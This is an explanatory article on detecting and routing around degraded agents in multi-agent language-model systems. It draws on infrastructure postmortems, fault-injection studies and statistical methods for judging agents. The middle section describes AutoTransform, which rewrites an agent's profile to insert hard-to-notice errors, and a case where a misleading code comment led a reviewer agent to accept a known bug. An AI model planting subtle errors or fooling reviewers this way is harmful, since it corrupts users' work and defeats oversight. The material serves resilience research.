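# How multi-agent systems move work away from a failing agent

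## What does it mean for an agent to fail while it keeps answering?

A multi-agent system divides a stream of queries among several agents, each usually a language model with its own tools and memory. A coordinator decides which agent gets each query. It may be a central router, a manager agent or a set of rules that the agents apply locally. When an agent fails, the coordinator should send its queries to the others. This is fairly easy if the agent stops answering, but much harder if it keeps giving bad answers.

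Six agents might share a stream of queries evenly, each answering 85% correctly, until one falls to 55% but still replies promptly and in the proper format. If that agent had crashed, the coordinator would have sent its unanswered query elsewhere after a timeout (a limit on how long the coordinator waits). The degraded agent triggers no timeout because it still answers every query. A single wrong answer is weak evidence that an agent has degraded, because healthy agents also get 15% wrong and the degraded agent still gets more than half right. The difference between error rates of 15% and 45% shows only over many answers.

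### Crashes and gray failures

Cloud engineers met this problem before anyone built systems of language-model agents. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They attributed most cloud incidents to gray failure, meaning faults too subtle to detect quickly and definitively, though they based this on experience and gave no count. They also argued that most fault-tolerance methods assume a component either works correctly or stops.

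In Huang and colleagues' model, a system serves users, which may be people or other programs. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health, and a reactor acts on what the observer finds. If both the observer and the users detect a fault, as in a crash, repair soon follows. If only the observer detects one, it is either an early warning or a false alarm. They define a gray failure as a case where at least one user finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, a mismatch they call differential observability. Their simplest example is a program whose request handler is stuck while a separate module keeps sending a heartbeat, the regular signal that a component is alive. The monitor receives the heartbeat and detects no fault, while the client gets no service.

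One of their Azure incidents closely resembles a coordinator assigning work to a failing agent. A data server in the storage service was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, the component that assigns data to servers. The manager kept sending writes, and the server crashed, rebooted with the same shortage and received more writes. Eventually a failure detector detected the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. The removal, together with a flaw in the replication process, reduced the available storage and put pressure on the healthy servers. More of them then failed in the same way, and the failure cascaded. Removing the server was justified, but it did more harm than continuing to send it writes had done.

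Redundancy can also work against the system. In a data-centre network with *n* core switches, a request that fans out to *m* servers crosses any given switch with probability 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*, which approaches 1 as *m* grows. The same arithmetic applies to agents: a query handled by only one of the six agents reaches the degraded one a sixth of the time, but a job cut into six subtasks, each assigned at random, reaches it about two-thirds of the time.

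Byzantine fault tolerance is a family of protocols that let a system outvote its faulty members. The protocols work as long as fewer than a third of the machines misbehave, in any way at all, so they cover gray failure as a special case. Huang and colleagues would rather find the fault. They object that if the protocol hides a component's faults, operators may never replace the component, and the number of faulty ones can grow past what the protocol tolerates.

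Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the concept of gray failure to language models in *MeshHeal*, a system that reviews, excludes and readmits agents. They define a gray-failed agent as one that stays reachable, follows the communication protocol and returns well-formed responses, but solves some tasks less well than it normally does. Because the comparison is with the agent's own normal level, an agent that was always right 55% of the time is weak but not degraded. The decline must also last, so a single mistake does not count. This usage differs slightly from that of Huang and colleagues, for whom a gray failure ends once the observer detects it. For Chen and colleagues it lasts until the agent recovers. The newer usage suits agents better, since an agent is still degraded after a coordinator has spotted the decline.

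### What makes an agent's answers worse

Chen and colleagues name five causes: transient faults in the servers that run the model, a change in the model backend, corrupted or overfull context, stale memory, and broken external tools. They do not estimate how common each cause is. It matters to the coordinator which causes are temporary, because it gains nothing by waiting for an agent that will not recover.

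- A serving fault may clear by itself. A changed or misconfigured backend stays as it is until its operator reverts it, and the operator is often another company, which may not know that anything is wrong. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that some older hardware gave slightly worse results. The team removed it from the fleet.
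- Trouble in the context, the text that the model has before it as it works, normally ends with the conversation. When a Codex session nears the limit of its context, the model summarises the conversation and carries on from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance falls as these summaries accumulate within a session, and Tibo advised users to start a new conversation where possible. A coordinator can do the same by resetting the agent.
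- Stale memory outlives the conversation, because the agent stores it outside the context and reads it back later. A reset does not help; someone has to correct or delete the entries.
- A broken tool may come back when an outage ends or may need repair. Until then it harms only the tasks that depend on it, so the agent can look perfectly sound on everything else.

### Three bugs in Claude, August to September 2025

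Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces complaints about the company's language model Claude to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a much longer context. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, the spreading of requests over servers, unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because routing was "sticky", follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

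On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt the model's output. It occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. Around the same time, new code for choosing the next token (the word or word fragment that a model writes in one step) exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, but Anthropic had removed the workaround because it believed its engineers had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

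Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. It rolled back the corrupting configuration on 2 September, deployed the routing fix on 4 September, thirty days after that error began, and dealt with the compiler bug model by model until 12 September. Anthropic reported mitigations for every cause that day in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, and closed the incident five days later.

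Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, even though the company ran benchmarks, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups before each release. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes them harder to detect in tests. Symptoms differed by platform and pointed to no single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. The company has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where this kind of routing error would show up.

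The size of the effect must have mattered too. Anthropic didn't publish how much accuracy a misrouted request lost, but assume it was 30 percentage points, as for the degraded agent in the six-agent example. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, average accuracy would have fallen by about a quarter of a point, too little for an ordinary benchmark run to detect. At 16%, it would have fallen by nearly five points.

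The load-balancing change is the most instructive part for a coordinator, because a mechanism that spread work without regard to answer quality multiplied the affected share of requests twentyfold. Misrouting also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Agents that nominally ran the same model could therefore have differed in quality depending on where they ran it.

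### The same problem in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes problems in the software around the model that made Claude Code worse. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, to cut delays. It restored the old setting on 7 April after users objected. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep replies short made Claude's code worse.

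Detection went no better than the year before. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The bug that discarded reasoning had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. The instruction on length had gone through weeks of testing without a visible regression, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected, so the scale of this episode is hard to compare with that of 2025. The episode shows that an agent can get worse while its underlying model stays the same.

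Ordinary failover would have caught none of this. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an article in a practitioner's newsletter, points out that software which switches providers when it receives an error does nothing about a valid reply with worse content. The article also notes that in both episodes the vendor learned of the drop in quality from its users.

Complaints are still an unreliable measure of decline. The Codex team investigated similar reports in October 2025 and, as Tibo wrote, found no single large fault that explained them. Besides the old hardware and the repeated summaries, it found several smaller problems, including a bug in token selection that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some declines also end quickly. According to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a third-party copy of an OpenAI status entry, OpenAI began investigating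 reports of worse performance on 15 May 2026 and declared full recovery two days later.

### The coordinator's loop and how to assess it

A coordinator that doesn't wait for complaints has to be both observer and reactor. In the six-agent example, this would work roughly as follows.

1. Observe. The coordinator records which agent gave which answer, and for what kind of query.
2. Judge. Another model, a peer agent, a test or a person scores the answers, and the coordinator compares each agent's scores with what it should expect. Attribution can go wrong here. In Azure a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine, and the failure detector would then blame the machine's own computing cluster. An agent that receives bad material from another agent is open to the same injustice.
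3. Reallocate. Queries move from the suspect to the other five agents, a few at a time or all at once. In the second case the coordinator has excluded the agent.
4. Probe. An excluded agent produces no answers, and so no evidence that it has recovered. From time to time the coordinator sends it a task to find out.
5. Readmit. If the probes go well, the agent returns to ordinary work.

The agent's bad answers still reach users until enough scores have come in to justify moving its work to another agent, so Chen and colleagues also review each answer before the system uses it.

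They also supply most of the measures, which come from older work on fault tolerance. Tasks are numbered in the order the system receives them. An agent's decline begins at task *b*, and *c* is the first task from *b* onward at which the agent is out of ordinary work. The agent recovers at task *r*, and from task *u* it is back in ordinary work for the rest of the observed period. For example, *b* could be 300, *c* 420, *r* 900 and *u* 1,000.

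| Measure | Definition | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during degradation | Share of the system's final answers that are right while an agent is degraded | Depends on the coordinator |
| Detection delay | *c* − *b* | 120 tasks |
| False exclusion | Number of healthy agents that the coordinator excludes | None |
| Closure | Whether the agent stays excluded from *c* until *r*, apart from probes | Yes, if no ordinary task reaches it between 420 and 900 |
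| Readmission delay | *u* − *r* | 100 tasks |
| Cost | Model calls or tokens per task, with reviews and probes included | Depends on the coordinator |

The delays are measured in tasks across the whole system. If six agents share the work evenly, the degraded agent answers only about 20 of 120 tasks, and about nine of those answers would be wrong instead of the usual three.

No measure is very informative without the others. A coordinator that excluded all six agents at the outset would have zero detection delay and perfect closure, but it would answer no queries. A coordinator that sent every query to all six agents and took a vote might keep its accuracy high, but it would make six times as many agent calls and might never identify the agent at fault.

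Researchers who degrade an agent on purpose can measure the delays *b* and *r* exactly, but outside the laboratory nobody knows either one at the time. Anthropic, for example, learned that its routing error had started on 5 August only through an investigation it opened weeks later.

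## How much damage does one degraded agent do if nobody reacts?

The damage depends on how much of the work passes through the agent and on how many of its mistakes later steps correct. In the earlier six-agent example, each agent is right 85% of the time until one falls to 55%. If they share the queries evenly and each query needs only one agent, average accuracy falls from 85% to (5 × 85% + 55%)/6 = 80%.

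The loss is larger when three of the agents work in a chain, each building on the previous agent's result. If all three steps must be right, errors are independent and no step repairs an earlier one, the chain succeeds 0.85³ of the time, or about 0.61. With one agent at 0.55, the success rate is 0.85² × 0.55, or about 0.40. The same decline in one agent therefore lowers the success rate by nearly 22 points in the chain, compared with five in the pool.

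Adding agents reduces the damage in a pool but not in a chain. In a pool of *n* agents, a fall of *d* in one agent's accuracy lowers the average accuracy by *d*/*n*. In a chain, a fall from 0.85 to 0.55 in one agent's accuracy multiplies the success rate by 0.55/0.85, so the system loses about 35% of its successes however long the chain is. Many real systems combine the two. If a coordinator splits each job into three steps and gives each step to a random member of a pool whose average accuracy has fallen from 0.85 to 0.80, the job success rate falls from about 0.61 to 0.51.

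These calculations assume that only one agent declines. Agents in a pool often run the same model, so a single backend fault could lower all six to 0.55. The pool would then lose 30 points and have no healthy agent to take over. The chain figures also assume that nobody checks the work. If a check after each step repaired half of all errors, one degraded agent would lower the chain's success from 0.79 to 0.66.

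### Why a faulty manager is worst

Some systems route every task through a manager agent, which reads it and tells the workers what to do. Suppose the manager must interpret a query correctly before one of six workers answers it, and that manager and workers are each right 85% of the time. The system then succeeds on 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of queries. If one worker falls to 55%, the workers' average accuracy falls to 80%, and the system's success rate drops to 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. If the manager falls to 55% instead, the success rate drops to 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47%. The manager's decline lowers the success rate six times as much because it affects every query, while the worker's affects one in six.

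A manager's mistakes are also harder to catch. If a worker correctly follows a wrong instruction, a reviewer who compares the answer with the instruction will find no fault. Moving queries between workers doesn't help, since they all receive instructions from the same manager. If the manager is also the coordinator, it has to detect its own degradation. In Chen and colleagues' *MeshHeal* experiments, the accuracy of a system with a mandatory manager fell from 0.787 to 0.424 when the manager and one worker degraded together.

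### Faulty agents in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of one faulty agent on six existing systems. The paper is by a different team from *Gray Failure*. The work dates from 2024, and its main models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

The team sorted the systems by how their agents communicate. In a linear system, each agent sends messages only to the next. Agents in a flat system talk back and forth without a leader. A hierarchical system combines both patterns, with one agent above the others.

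| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | Five, organised like a software company | Code engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | Analyst, coder and tester | Coder |
| Flat | Camel | A "user" that instructs an assistant and refines its work | Assistant |
| Flat | SPP | One model in two to five roles | Programmer |
| Hierarchical | MAD | Two debaters and a judge | One debater |
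| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | Four, working over several rounds | Solver |

The four tasks were solving 164 programming problems, answering 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating 100 sentences that contain ambiguous words, and comparing 80 pairs of chatbot replies. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming. Every task had a score from 0 to 100.

The team created faults in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile, the instructions that define its role. The model identifies the agent's task, lists ways of getting it wrong that are hard to notice, and writes a profile that keeps the agent's functions but adds these errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages to other agents. It selects each message with a set probability and replaces a set share of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. By default, it altered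 a fifth of every message.

AutoTransform is closer to a real degraded agent, but its error rate is hard to control. GPT-3.5 agents told to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code did so in less than 2% on average.

Averaged over both models and both methods, the hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points, the flat ones 10.5 and the linear ones 23.7. These are differences in score, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Relative to the original scores, the losses were about 9%, 17% and 39%.

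Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can choose a sound one. That is plausible, but they tested only two systems per structure, and the systems differed in many ways besides structure. The faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was also always a subordinate, so the result is good evidence for putting a healthy judge over a faulty debater but doesn't show what happens when the judge is faulty.

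The ranking only partly held on another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Under AutoTransform, the hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, the flat ones 37.8 and the linear ones 61.9. Under AutoInject, the hierarchical systems again lost the least (20.5 points), but the flat ones lost more (40.2) than the linear ones (35.1).

In a smaller test, the team used AutoTransform on the agents that hand out the work. Camel's programming score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty "user". MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Both gaps are in the direction the manager arithmetic predicts, but they amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164. A test with two faulty agents gave a clearer result. On the arithmetic questions, AgentVerse scored 14 (seven right answers) when AutoTransform had corrupted the solver and the critic, but only 2 (one right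 answer) when it had corrupted the solver and the planner.

### Which mistakes did the most harm

Programming lost the most, an average of 22.6 points. Arithmetic lost 9.9, comparing replies 5.4 and translation 4.7. One wrong line can break a program, but a translation with one badly chosen word may still score well.

The damage grew with the share of messages that contained errors. Without faults, the six systems averaged 64.7 on programming. AutoInject altered a fifth of the lines in each message it corrupted. The average fell to 60.6 when it corrupted 20% of the faulty agent's messages, 52.9 at 40%, 47.5 at 60% and 39.2 at 100%. An agent that only occasionally makes errors therefore does modest damage, but it would also take longer to identify.

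Adding more errors to each message had less effect beyond a point. With 20% of messages corrupted, altering two-fifths of the lines instead of one-fifth lowered the average score from 60.6 to 53.1, but altering three-fifths lowered it no further. Huang and colleagues suggest that a message full of errors stands out, so the other agents ask for a correction. In a few settings, an injected error raised the score because the agents fixing it also fixed an older mistake.

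Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. Self-collaboration checks its code with a compiler, and syntax errors barely affected it, lowering its score from 76.2 to 75.6. When AutoInject instead added semantic errors, which leave code that runs but does the wrong thing, the score fell to 40.9. Misleading comments could also lead reviewers to accept faulty code. In one example, an agent noticed a bug, then accepted the same code once a comment said the bug had been corrected.

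### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two defences in Self-collaboration and Camel, on programming tasks only. The Challenger changes every agent's profile so that the agent can dispute what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, checks them and corrects any errors.

The Challenger and the Inspector both worked well in Self-collaboration. AutoTransform had lowered its score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4 and the two together to 75.0, which recovered 96.4% of the loss. AutoInject had lowered the score to 40.9, and the Challenger raised it to 72.0, the Inspector to 67.7 and the two together to 73.8. When there were no faults, the defences lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, to 74.6 with the Challenger alone.

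These recoveries are large, but the conditions were favourable. All the agents ran the same model, so a healthy agent could usually do the faulty one's job. The Inspector also worked correctly, but it had to read every message, which adds model calls even when all agents are healthy. Neither defence records which agent made the mistakes, so the faulty agent keeps receiving work and the others keep repairing it.

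### Does structure still matter in 2026?

A system's structure also affected the damage in experiments from 2026, but the hierarchical structure was not the safest. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, delayed, dropped, truncated or altered messages between agents. They ran more than 29,000 trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks, including web tasks, software engineering and office work. Under these faults, the flat system completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential system 3.3% and the hierarchical system 3.2%.

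The two studies use the labels "flat" and "hierarchical" for different designs, so this ranking only appears to reverse the earlier one. In the flat system of Zhou and colleagues, the deciding agent received the worker's evidence both directly and through a verifier. Their hierarchical system had a supervisor over a single worker, so the supervisor had no second version to compare. The hierarchical systems that did well in 2024 did offer that comparison. In both studies, a second source of the same information seems to have protected the system. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a better model rescued less than 5%.

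The 53% figure is probably too optimistic for a degraded agent, though. The faults damaged messages but not the agents, and the direct route carried the undamaged evidence. A degraded worker would have sent the same bad evidence down both routes, so the second route would help only if it came from a different worker.

Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% also gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, because the next agent could still read the message and carried on.

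Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing a failing worker with a failing manager in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They introduced factual errors into six workflows running on three Qwen models, either in one agent's input or in input that several agents share. An error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average, while a shared error lowered it by 16 to 27. A manager's wrong instruction is a shared error in this sense, and so is a stale memory that every agent reads.

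Workflows that scored higher without faults were not necessarily more robust. On Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut the score of a mesh of agents from 0.38 to 0.08, while the score of a workflow with feedback rounds fell only from 0.34 to 0.28. In a separate test on the same model, Yu and colleagues disabled selected agent functions, and accuracy fell from about 0.32 to 0.17. Restoring the original prompt of one well-chosen agent brought accuracy back to 0.31.

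Agents that keep reusing each other's text can spread an error much further than a single pass would. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through four layouts. Between 82% and 100% of the agents eventually adopted it, with the highest share where a central agent connected the others.

### Which faults a chain absorbs

The chain arithmetic assumed that no step repairs an earlier one. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, tested when that is true. (They are not the *MeshHeal* team.) They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a series of arithmetic steps, each of which used the previous result, and introduced a fault through the prompt. The five kinds of fault came from MAST, a published catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems:

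- a tool that fails when the model calls it
- ambiguous delegation, where the instruction leaves the intended operation unclear
- context pollution, where the context contains corrupted information
- conflicting outputs from different sub-agents
- premature action, where a step goes ahead too early.

The team tested each kind of fault in 30 runs of the arithmetic version. It then ran 30 more per fault with the same calculation presented as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. It also repeated the arithmetic version on two other Claude models. The table shows the share of runs that ended in the right answer.

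| Fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan approval | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Context pollution | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Premature action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the arithmetic version, the model made up for tool errors by doing the sum itself. It sometimes guessed what an ambiguous instruction meant. The other three faults almost always reached the final answer, and the strongest model did hardly better than the weakest.

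Framing changed the rates more than it changed their order. When the sums were reframed as a loan application, recovery from tool errors fell from 30 runs out of 30 to 21, a drop too large to put down to chance. Successes with ambiguous instructions rose from 9 to 12. The paper suggests that the business roles helped the model interpret those instructions, but the difference could easily be noise.

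Retrying did not repair the hidden faults, because they were still in the prompt on the second attempt. In a further test, a model that received the correct previous result and permission to fix anomalies recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool errors, compared with 8% without that result.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen and colleagues also ran 750 trials on chains of three to seven steps, with one error in the first step. Excluding tool errors, the error corrupted an average of 0.9 later steps in three-step chains and 4.7 in seven-step chains. They concede that part of this increase follows from the design, since every step depends on the one before.

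The experiment used a single Claude model for every stage and did not make any agent persistently worse over a run of tasks. It therefore measures how far a bad output travels, but not how often a degraded agent would produce one. The damage to the chain in the opening example depends on both. The chain might lose almost nothing if the agent's extra errors came from a broken calculator that the model could do without, but it could lose the full 22 points if they came from false figures in the agent's context.

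## How can a coordinator tell that an agent's answers have got worse?

A coordinator cannot observe an agent's accuracy, so it has to infer it from other signals, each of which misses some faults. The first signal in the table takes the fewest resources to collect and is the weakest. The last is the outcome of the whole task, which matters most to the user but does not identify the agent at fault.

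| Signal | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tool errors | Whether a usable reply arrived | Almost nothing | Well-formed wrong answers |
| Questions with known answers | Accuracy on a fixed test | One extra call per question | Faults that the test does not touch |
| Scores from a judge | How good the real answers look to another model | One extra call per scored answer | Errors that the judge would also make |
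| Agreement with other agents | How often agents give the same answer | Several answers to each question | Errors that the agents share |
| Comparison with a reference sample | Whether the model's outputs have changed | From cents to hundreds of dollars a year | Whether the change is for the worse |
| Success of the whole task | Whether the work was right in the end | Nothing, if someone checks the result anyway | Which agent caused a failure |

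### Format and tool errors

Some signals come from an agent's ordinary work. The router in *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rates each agent's recent reliability from completed tasks, timeouts, errors, correctly formatted output, availability and steady response times. Such a rating falls quickly when a server crashes or a tool stops responding, but it barely moves when an agent's accuracy drops from 85% to 55% and its replies are still correctly formatted. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, describe the same weakness in Portkey and LiteLLM, two routers in production use that rely on ordinary failover.

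Stricter format checks can catch a little more. A character filter and a compiler would have caught some of the corrupted output Claude produced in 2025 using very little compute, but neither detects a fluent wrong answer.

### Questions with known answers

The coordinator can also send each agent questions whose answers it already knows. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that asking a model 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra every hour would cost $332 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The paper also mentions DailyBench, which ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

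A coordinator can detect a large decline by testing the agent on 100 questions. If the agent's true accuracy is 85%, the standard error of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, so a fall to 55% would be obvious. A drop of 3%, like the one Anthropic eventually found with a broader evaluation in April 2026, would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

The test also has to resemble the agent's real work. Algebra questions cannot reveal a broken search tool, and a question asked in a fresh session cannot reveal a fault that arises in long conversations. The best test questions therefore go through the same tools, memory and servers as ordinary queries. The coordinator should change the questions from time to time, since an agent with a memory may store the answers.

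### Scores from a judge

Most real queries come without a known answer, so the coordinator needs a judge to score the replies. The judge can be quite small, as Chu and colleagues used a model with one billion parameters that took an average of 64 milliseconds to score each reply.

A judge's mistakes shrink the decline that the coordinator observes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, the judge accepts a fraction 0.3 + 0.6*a* of its answers. When the agent's accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, the acceptance rate falls from 81% to 63%, so the coordinator sees a drop of 18 points instead of 30. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the acceptance rate would stay the same however far accuracy fell.

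A judge model is especially likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had strong models grade other models, treating each judge's own answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. If an agent becomes less accurate than its judge, the judge may therefore overrate it, making the decline harder for the coordinator to detect.

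Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on answers of known quality. This gives the rates at which the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, which the coordinator can use to estimate the share of correct answers from the judge's score. In the example, a score of 63% gives (0.63 − 0.3)/0.6 = 55%. The estimate is only approximate after an agent gets worse, because its mistakes may differ from those in the calibration set.

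### Agreement with other agents

If several agents answer the same question, the coordinator can use their agreement as evidence of answer quality without a judge. The simplest approach is to count how often each agent sides with the majority. This overrates a weak agent, because its own vote helps form the majority and counts as much as a good agent's.

Dawid and Skene published a better method in 1979, and crowdsourcing researchers later adopted it to rate online workers. It estimates the true answers and each worker's error rates together, when neither is known in advance.

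1. Guess the answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each worker's error rates. For every true answer *k*, record how often the worker replies *l*. The resulting table, *C*(*k*, *l*), is the worker's confusion matrix.
3. Use those rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is. With three workers who reply *l*₁, *l*₂ and *l*₃, the probability of answer *k* is proportional to π(*k*) × *C*₁(*k*, *l*₁) × *C*₂(*k*, *l*₂) × *C*₃(*k*, *l*₃), where π(*k*) is the share of questions whose answer is *k*.
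4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose three workers answer the same 400 yes-or-no questions. A and B are right 85% of the time and C 55%, but nobody knows these accuracies. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single accuracy for each worker instead of a full matrix and assumes that yes and no are equally common. If the workers err independently, the expected pattern of votes is as follows.

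| Vote | Questions | Estimated chance that the majority is right, first round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 163 | 98.9% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 135 | 96.0% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 51 | 66.3% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 51 | 66.3% |

A and B each agree with the majority on 349 questions, or 87.3%, and C on 265, or 66.3%. These percentages are the first estimates of the agents' accuracy, and C's is 11 points too high. The last column is based on these estimates. When A and B disagree, their votes cancel because their estimated accuracy is the same, so the majority is only as reliable as C.

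The method then recalculates each worker's accuracy from these probabilities. C no longer gets full credit for agreeing with a doubtful majority, so its estimated accuracy drops to 58.6%, while A and B move to 85.5%. The next two rounds give C 56.2% and 55.4%. The estimates settle at 55% for C and 85% for the others, without anyone having marked the answers right or wrong.

The method requires three answers per question, though the coordinator can limit this to a sample of its queries. Two agents alone are not enough, because how often they agree doesn't show which of them is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that sorted code comments into categories, and supplied the missing information by using 400 human labels to set the starting values.

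The basic method also doesn't account for the difficulty of the questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a related model, GLAD, when some questions are much harder than others. GLAD gives each worker one ability and each question one difficulty. Neither model accounts for a worker getting worse over time, so a coordinator has to use only recent answers with either one.

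### When agents make the same mistakes

The three-worker example depends on the workers' errors being independent. Suppose B and C run the same model, whose accuracy has fallen to 55%, and always give the same answer, while A is still right 85% of the time. B and C now form the majority on every question, so the method rates them at 100%. A matches them only 53.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45), so the method rates A at 53.5% and the coordinator would exclude its only healthy agent.

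Real models share many, though not all, of their errors. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Part of the gap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. The coordinator has the same problem either way, because the agents that choose this option still outvote the one that does not.

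Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. With accuracy and the other recorded features held constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

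Later work found the same problem in panels of judges. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges can be worth only about two independent ones. If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, then by a standard formula, *n* votes are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.44 reduces nine votes to two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds that errors can remain dependent even when each judge is highly accurate, so a larger panel may repeat the same mistake.

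Several remedies are available, though none removes the problem.

- The coordinator can measure how often each pair of agents shares errors on questions with known answers, and compare agents that rarely do. This is more reliable than going by the name of the company.
- It can use a statistical model that allows for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with a model of the links between judges. It avoids sorting them into separate families, because judges also overlap in training data and prompts.
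- It can limit what an agent gains by agreeing. Guan and colleagues cap the reward for matching the final vote and combine it with other signals. They also suggest reducing that reward when an outside check contradicts the vote.

### Has the model behind the agent changed?

A coordinator that rents its models can test whether the provider is still serving the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. It compares a sample of text from the service today with one from a reference, such as the same service last month.

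The test sends each version the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, and measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The distance between the versions is the average similarity within the old sample, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between them. If old replies match each other in 20 positions, new ones also match each other in 20, and old and new match in 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. Without a change, it would be close to zero. To allow for chance, the test shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and checks how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

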